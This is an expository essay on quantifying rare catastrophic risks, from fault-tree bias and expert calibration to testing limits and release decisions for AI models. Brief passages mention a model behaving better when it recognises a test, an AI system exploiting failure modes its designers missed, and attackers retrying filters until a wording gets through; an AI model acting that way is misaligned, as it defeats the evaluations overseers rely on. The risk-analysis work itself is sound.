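Engineers build fault trees partly to make up for the limits of intuition, but intuition affects how people read the trees. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of students saw the full diagram, which had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, each with a list of specific faults, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw the same diagram with three of the main branches missing. All the students read a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

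Anyone who notices that the ignition is missing should move its share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, shown here as average percentages:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
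| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief, such as vandalism | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first shortened version, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have grown sixfold but less than doubled. The students spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. In a second study, omitting branches also lowered people's estimates of how often cars fail to start.

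The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to "all other problems", and those who saw the first shortened tree gave 21.5%, when the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students who saw the same tree made about 16%, though there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject also did better but still failed to adjust fully.

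Part of the shortfall may be reasonable. A student can assume that whoever drew the tree listed the main causes, or may count an ignition fault as a battery problem when the tree has no better branch for it. But people who review a real risk model can also assume that it lists the main causes. A reviewer who received TEPCO's analysis of faults inside its reactors could easily have taken the list as roughly complete, although it did not cover tsunamis.

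The experiment suggests that modellers who fill in the "other" line by looking at their own finished tree will probably make it too small. It is also a reason not to use a panel of experts to check a model they have already seen. It is safer to have the experts write down their own scenarios first and compare them with the tree afterwards. In a similar exercise, Klein's "premortem", a project team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down the reasons. People find more faults when told that the failure has already happened, and the exercise makes it acceptable for doubters to speak.

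Modellers can also shift people's judgements without leaving anything out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of a fault tree more weight when it was split into two. A company that drew "misuse" as one box and "accidents" as five would probably lead its reviewers to give accidents more weight, whether or not it meant to.

### Scoring the experts

People also tend to be too sure of the numbers they give. Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were correct 73% of the time, and those given at a million to 1 or more were correct 90% of the time. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it in 20% to 50% of cases instead of 2%.

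Experts make this error too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it gave way, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed. If the ranges had been sound and independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 times. Slovic and colleagues note that the *Reactor Safety Study* set its bounds by the same procedure, which helps explain the Lewis review's criticism of its error bands.

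Structured expert elicitation tries to deal with this by testing the experts before anyone relies on them. The best-documented version is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician. It works in five steps:

1. Analysts write the questions they want answered, and add about ten seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts know them or soon will.
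2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time, and below the high one 95% of the time.
3. The analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy, Cooke's term for calibration, on the seed questions.
4. They score informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert who says "between zero and a billion" every time is safe but no help.
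5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, drop anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and take a weighted average of the remaining answers.

*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, which documents a study of an invasive fish, defines the accuracy score as a p-value. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If pᵢ are those shares, sᵢ are the shares that the expert achieved, and n is the number of seed questions, then

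D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), and accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2nD),

where χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose three invented experts answer ten seed questions about AI safeguards, such as how many of 200 attacks got past last year's filter. The informativeness scores below are invented too, and the cutoff for accuracy is 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each bin | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
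|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0 |

Carl gives the narrowest ranges and would probably impress people most in a meeting, but six of the ten true values fell outside his ranges. The panel then estimates the probability that a new safeguard fails. Ana says 0.30, Ben 0.10 and Carl 0.01. The simple average is about 0.14 and the weighted average is about 0.25.

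In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reported that the best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score about 890,000 times that of the worst. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies.

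That comparison favours the method because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Robert Clemen raised this objection and tried a fairer test on 14 earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time and predicting its answer with weights set on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a clear advantage for performance weights, but they found none when they extended it to 40.

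Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is the correct 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then tests that forecast on the tail that was removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. After ten tosses, performance weighting looks about a hundred times worse than it is.

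Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) have since added 16 studies to the data.

On questions that had played no part in setting the weights, the weighted panels' accuracy scores were about three-quarters of those of the simple averages. The weighted panels still did better overall because they were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since accuracy scores within one panel often differ by a factor of thousands. For many purposes the added information outweighs that loss, but a regulator who mainly fears underestimating a disaster might prefer the wider ranges of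 the simple average.

The tests also cover only the seed questions. Analysts turn to experts when they can't observe the real answer, so they can rarely check whether people who do well on seed questions, such as how a filter performed last year, also do well on questions about a future catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein's point about fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt that they do. But an expert who fails on the seed questions gives no reason for confidence on harder ones, so the method is more convincing for identifying which experts to ignore than which to trust.

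### Forecasters, and events too rare to score

In the best-known test of expert forecasting, the political scientist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from nearly 300 professionals, starting in the 1980s, and compared them with what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

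A later forecasting tournament, run by a research agency of the US intelligence services, gave a more hopeful result. Tetlock's team, which won, started with more than 3,000 volunteers, scored their forecasts, and picked out a small group of "superforecasters" on their record alone. This fits the conditions for skilled intuition better than it may seem to, because most of the questions had answers within months and forecasters got steady feedback. Colson and Cooke take the result as support for weighting people by performance.

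Forecasters often split a hard question into parts, as a fault tree does. Donald MacGregor's 2001 review of the experiments supported splitting for quantities that people have little feel for. If someone multiplies five estimates that are each typically off by a factor of two, independent errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about five. If all five errors are in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32. Splitting can also inflate the answer. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A team that estimates the probability of a catastrophe route by route may therefore get a higher total than one that estimates it as a whole, though leaving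 out a route will lower the total.

Almost none of this research tests the low probabilities that matter most for a release decision. As with reactor accidents, testing them would take a very long record. If a forecaster gives events a 1 in 1,000 chance, it takes about 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events occurring, to be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher. No tournament has asked enough questions of that kind, and there aren't thousands of comparable unprecedented events to ask about. The overconfidence experiments suggest that people go most wrong when they claim near certainty, but the subjects were answering quiz questions. It is unknown whether a superforecaster's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is better than an engineer's.

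### Words and coloured boxes

Many experts would rather say "unlikely" than give a figure they can't defend, but their listeners then assume figures of their own. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

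People can misread probability words even when they have the official definitions. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers sentences from the reports together with the definitions, and many still gave figures well above 10%. Their estimates were closer to the definitions when the sentences themselves included the numbers. Kent's colleagues could all sign the same sentence because it hid their disagreement, and members of a release committee who agree that a risk is "low" may also have different probabilities in mind.

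Organisations often combine such words in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, in which each box has a colour or a rank. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that these grids can give a higher rank to a smaller risk. Suppose a company counts a yearly likelihood of 1% to 10% as medium and anything above that as high, and a loss of $1 million to $10 million as medium:

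| Risk | Likelihood per year | Loss | Boxes | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $9 million | Medium, medium | $810,000 |
| B | 11% | $1.1 million | High, medium | $121,000 |
| C | 1.1% | $1.1 million | Medium, medium | $12,100 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is nearly seven times as large, and it rates A and C as equal, although A's expected loss is 67 times C's. Cox found that the errors are worst when the more harmful events are also the rarer ones. In that case a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. This is the normal situation in safety work, because severe accidents are usually rarer than mild ones. Finer boxes would reduce the errors, but the company could have compared A and B without a matrix, since its rough estimates already showed that A does eight times the damage at almost the same likelihood.

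## Theory: how far a probability can be known for a failure never seen

A company can test a model far more often than a forecaster can make predictions. If it sees no failures in 10,000 test conversations, it can use elementary probability to calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone would have noticed a failure. For the most serious risks from frontier AI, one of these conditions often doesn't hold, so any probability has to rest partly on judgement. A rough probability is sometimes enough to decide whether to release the model.

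### What a clean record proves

Suppose each conversation goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

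After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,300. After 10 million, it is about 1 in 3.3 million. If the finished service handles 100 million conversations a day, the first limit allows up to 30,000 daily failures and the second up to 30. Those numbers may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is usable instructions for a biological weapon.

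The true rate could also be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit. And a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass by luck one time in 20. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, says regulators and the law must explicitly allow for this chance. The certificate uses a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the limit after 10,000 clean trials at about 1.2%, roughly 40 times the limit given by the rule of three. The paper concedes that such caution could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

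Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the question differently: how long will a program that has never failed keep going? For an observer who starts with no other information, the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So the program has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. For the invented service, 10 million failure-free test conversations equal 2.4 hours of use, and the chance of getting through the first day without a failure is 10/110, or about 9%. An observer with good reasons to expect a reliable program can be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who tests a program for only a thousand hours, and wants to be confident that it will run for a million without failure, must more or less believe that it will before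 the test begins.

A clean test record is weaker evidence when the failure would be rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used public set. Suppose a dangerous model would comply with 1% of them and an acceptable model with 0.5%. A clean result then favours the acceptable model by about 14 to 1. If both rates are ten times lower, it favours the acceptable model by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

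### Tests that resemble each other, and tests that resemble use

Test prompts are rarely independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version of a request will probably handle the rest. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 10,000 conversations then give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. Kaur calls the correction rough, but clustering does make a test with no failures less informative.

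A larger sample can't make up for testing on the wrong conversations. If the test conversations come from a different population than those in real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless somebody can justify a link between the two populations. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, and the prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

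The limit also depends on how well the grader, whether a person or a program, detects failures. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it can't recognise some kind of failure, no number of tests will put a limit on its probability. The same problem arises if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

### Why testing could not reach one in a billion

Aviation engineers met these limits when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait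 would be 114 years. Showing by the rule of three that the program met the requirement would take about three times as much running time, with no failures.

Engineers had hoped to shorten this by extrapolating from the fall in a program's failure rate as they fixed its faults. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

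The common faults appear first, so each further improvement takes longer. In a military-style command and control system for which Littlewood and Strigini give figures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the old record does not fully apply to the repaired program. Likewise, when a company retrains a model after a bad test result, the earlier record does not fully apply to the retrained model.

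A clean history of past products does not help much either. If a method of building software has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 7/8 for the executive in the previous section's example, who had approved six releases without a disaster.

AI companies have one advantage over the aircraft engineers because they can run enormous numbers of conversations in parallel. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could check even a very demanding requirement if the system handled few inputs in use and they could test inputs quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed two decades on that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The main doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and its marking could be trusted. They also denied having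 set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability testers can show, because that depends on the system and on the evidence testers can collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with engineers who concluded from this work that they should stop asking for probabilities, and with others who cited it to defend certifying software by the practices its makers had followed, with no probability attached. They thought that "we have limited grounds for confidence" was a useful result, and that only probabilities could express how limited those grounds were. In 1993 they wrote that if no one can show that a system meets a requirement, the choices are to deploy it with limited confidence, not to deploy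 it, or to set a looser requirement and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The rule of three treats all failures alike, but developers usually fix the ones they find. Before release, they want to know how likely the next session is to produce a new kind of failure. The standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 8 kinds of failure each appeared only once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 0.08%. The idea is that when many kinds have been seen only once, there are probably many more still unseen.

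*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit is misleading if the developer keeps checking it and stops at the first good result, because chance will eventually produce one. The paper's limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than limits based on the older formula.

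This partly measures completeness uncertainty, but it requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, and someone who can recognise a failure and judge whether it is new. It gives an upper limit on how often new failures happen but doesn't measure their severity. A 0.01% chance of a new failure is reassuring if the failure is as minor as a deleted file, but may not be if it is much worse.

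The NRC uses the term more broadly. In a draft of its guidance on uncertainty, the term covers both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for including in a PRA. Misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, belongs to the second group. The NRC addresses this uncertainty partly outside the calculation, by monitoring the plant and correcting what goes wrong. That works only if people can survive and reverse the first failure.

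AI models also lack the structure that makes a reactor's fault tree possible. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, each with a known failure rate, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network in this way.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

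An analyst who reports a one-in-a-billion risk has really reported the risk given that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that a decision-maker needs is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

In their example, the report gives P(X|A) as one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and supposes that even then the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The result is

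P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the figure further would barely change the risk.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Mistakes can enter through the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and knew how much was at stake, but they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. TEPCO made the same kind of error in its assumption about where earthquakes could start.

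Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle colliders. Before one opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential paper put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, more than a million times the reported risk.

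The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic rays had never destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. The Earth's survival was therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported the safety case's conclusion despite the flaw in its argument.

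The question arose again over whether the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva could create dangerous black holes. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. They praised the physicists for giving three separate arguments, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed. One of those physicists is reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) to have spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a level at which almost all of the risk comes from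 the chance of a mistake.

The weak point is P(X|not A), which amounts to what one would believe about the danger if the analysis had never been written. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. Critics said that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that pencils are harmless is infallible. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody can name a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. The reply is sound, but it makes the result depend on a judgement about which dangers have a plausible mechanism, and many physicists would have considered a black hole disaster less plausible than Ord and colleagues did.

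For larger risks the correction hardly matters. Suppose a model of cyberattacks gives a 1% chance of a serious incident. If there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, and a 5% chance of an incident if it is, the total rises only to 1.4%. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust claims of one in a billion, but not to discard ordinary estimates. It applies equally to an expert who says "one in a billion" without a calculation, because the expert's understanding may be wrong too.

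### Safeguards that fail together

General Electric got its one in a million by multiplying three 1-in-100 failure rates. If a model has three safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks, and they fail independently, one attack in a million will likewise get through. But if one attack in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, just over one in 1,000 will get through, a thousand times more, even if each safeguard still misses 1% overall. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, but testing all three together probably would, because 3,000 attacks of the same mix would have a 95% chance of including at least one that gets through.

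Butler and Finelli found the same problem in a popular scheme for safer software, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions written by teams that never speak to each other still fail on the same inputs. An AI company that trains two filters on similar examples should likewise expect them to fail together more often than independent filters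 would.

Such experiments can disprove independence but can't establish it at the low failure rates that matter. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and estimate the risk of joint failure hundreds of times too low.

### Attackers who adapt

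Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that PRA suits engineered systems but not terrorism, because terrorists, unlike the parts of a reactor, gather information and compare ways to attack before they choose. The probability of each attack then depends on the defences, and partly on the risk analysis itself. If a company guards the route it expects criminals to use most, the criminals have a reason to use another.

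A filter that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. A person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If that person publishes the wording that worked, everyone else's chance is close to 100% until the company blocks it. The 1% failure rate that testers measured is correct, but it applies only to a single attempt. Wisakanto and colleagues extend the concern to the AI system itself, which might find and exploit failure modes that its designers never considered.

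Companies can partly address this by hiring attackers who also adapt. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails to break the model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure would need about 4,400 entries to shift the odds as far. But a campaign counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The company must also measure the 90% by running the campaign against a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that companies almost never report this measurement. No campaign covers techniques that attackers invent after the release.

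Expert judgement has most of the same limits. An engineer who has watched a model for months without seeing a failure is also relying on a sample, usually a smaller one than the test record. The mechanics, like the students, overlooked missing branches of a fault tree. Brown and Cox warn that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack may be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

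Experts have an advantage in spotting false assumptions. Someone who helped build two filters may know that the filters share training data, and a tester may know that the test prompts were nothing like real attacks. Such knowledge can be enough to reject a one-in-a-million estimate, although it doesn't provide a better one.

### The break-even probability

Someone who despairs of estimating the risk still has to release the model or hold it back. Let B be the benefit of release, L the loss if it causes a disaster, and p the probability that it does. Release is better than withholding if B is greater than pL, which means that p must be below

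p* = B / L.

If release is worth $1 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability p* is 1 in 1,000. A company that releases the model is acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not anyone has written down a figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger launch, likewise argues that rough probabilities drawn from experts are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

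An executive can act as if p is below 1 in 1,000 without believing it, since they may have no settled belief or may never have compared the two sums. But critics can use the formula to ask the executive whether p is below 1 in 1,000. That is easier to answer than "what is the probability?", because it doesn't require a specific value for p.

Sometimes a very poor estimate is good enough to decide whether to release a system. In both cases below, the release is worth $1 billion, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the experts' range for the probability of disaster spans a factor of 1,000.

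| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Expected loss | Compared with 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 to $10 million | All below |
| Case 2 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30 | $33 million to $33 billion | On both sides |

In the first case the company should release the system, and further argument about the figure would be pointless. Even if there were a 1% chance that the analysis was flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it was, that would add only 1 in 10,000 to the risk, leaving the total well below the threshold.

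The second case is undecided. One response is to average over the range. If each power of ten in the range seems equally likely, the middle value is close to 1 in 1,000, but the mean is about 1 in 200 because the high values contribute much more to it. The expected loss is then $4.8 billion, and the company should not release. However, this result depends heavily on how one spreads belief over the range, which the experts have not specified.

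Comparing release with a delay can be more useful than comparing it with never releasing. Suppose that three more months of work would cost $50 million and halve the risk, which makes the delay worth its cost if p is above 1 in 10,000. In the second case, about five-sixths of the range, counted in powers of ten, lies above that level, so waiting looks sensible even though nobody knows the risk. In the first case, the whole range lies below it, so the delay would not be worth its cost.

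The break-even probability also depends on whose losses count. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the disaster, so its break-even probability would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. People who agree on the risk can therefore still disagree about whether to release the system.

Kaur uses the same reasoning to decide how much testing is enough. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either at the start, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 tests without a failure if a dangerous model would fail 1% of tests and an acceptable one 0.5%. If both failure rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000.

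### Ranges and precaution

Some theorists object to reducing a wide range of probabilities to one number. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to favour either colour in the second. Assigning a probability of one half to both urns leaves out the difference in how much is known about them.

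The alternative is to keep the range throughout the analysis, as an imprecise probability. If each of the three safeguards misses 1% of attacks and nobody knows how their failures are related, the chance that all three fail is between 0 and 1%, and no more exact statement is justified. Wisakanto and colleagues use a practical version of this approach, in which assessors choose bands as wide as a factor of ten, because exact figures for unprecedented events would imply knowledge that nobody has.

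A range needs its own decision rule. A cautious rule is to release only if the benefit exceeds the expected loss at the top of the range, which permits release in the first case above and forbids it in the second. When the harm could be severe and irreversible, precautionary rules go further and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe.

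Critics answer that precaution can forbid every option, including withholding a model. That model might have helped to stop a pandemic, so withholding it also has a terrible worst case, and the rule gives no guidance until somebody decides which disasters to count. A rule based only on the top of the range also leaves out everything else the experts know. It treats a 1-in-30 risk that most of them expect the same as one that a single pessimist refuses to rule out. The ends of the range are judgements too, so an opponent of release can always stretch it upward, and a company can narrow it by understating its uncertainty.

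Another objection is that B/L shrinks toward zero as L grows, so anyone who describes a big enough catastrophe seems able to block anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the problem is not relevant to AI because the proposed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but those probabilities are disputed.

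Precaution makes most sense when a delay would do little harm, when people would learn something about the risk in the meantime, and when the harm from a failure would be hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights often meets these conditions. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can admit a few users first instead of delaying release entirely. If the model handles a million conversations a day for ten days without a failure, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of about 1 failure in 3.3 million conversations, this time based on real use. This limit applies only to users like the first ones and to failures that the company would notice within ten days.

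## Quantified risk models for AI

A break-even probability shows how small a risk must be before release makes sense, but somebody still has to estimate the risk. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published three papers that try to estimate it for cyberattacks by people who use AI. Their models turn scores on hacking tests into an expected annual loss in dollars, with a range of uncertainty. The models show well which assumptions the estimate depends on, but they can't yet settle a release decision. The papers advise against using the figures for that purpose.

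Most companies rely on capability thresholds. Touzet and colleagues, who argue for the project, object that a test score should inform a risk estimate, not replace it. If a company knows only that its model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, it can't say how many more businesses criminals will rob with the model's help, or how much a new safeguard would reduce that number.

### From a test score to a loss in dollars

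Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it. The central formula is

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The modellers first listed combinations of attacker, target and method, grading attackers on a five-level scale from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. With advice from four security experts, they cut the list to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical to others, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

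They then broke each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network. A step went into the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does, so

P(success) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B),

where sᵢ is success at step i, sᵢ₋₁ is success at the step before it, and B is the AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

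The third step was to estimate a baseline, the value of each factor if attackers get no useful help from AI. The modellers based it on police and security-firm reports, news coverage and past cases, often two or three years old, and a security expert reviewed each scenario. Success rates are hard to find because attackers seldom publish their failures. Murray and colleagues also worry that a reviewer who sees a finished baseline will stay too close to it, much as the mechanics did with the shortened fault tree.

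The study used two hacking benchmarks, chosen from more than 20, to represent what AI can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the study ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, although one of the study's nine scenarios is phishing.

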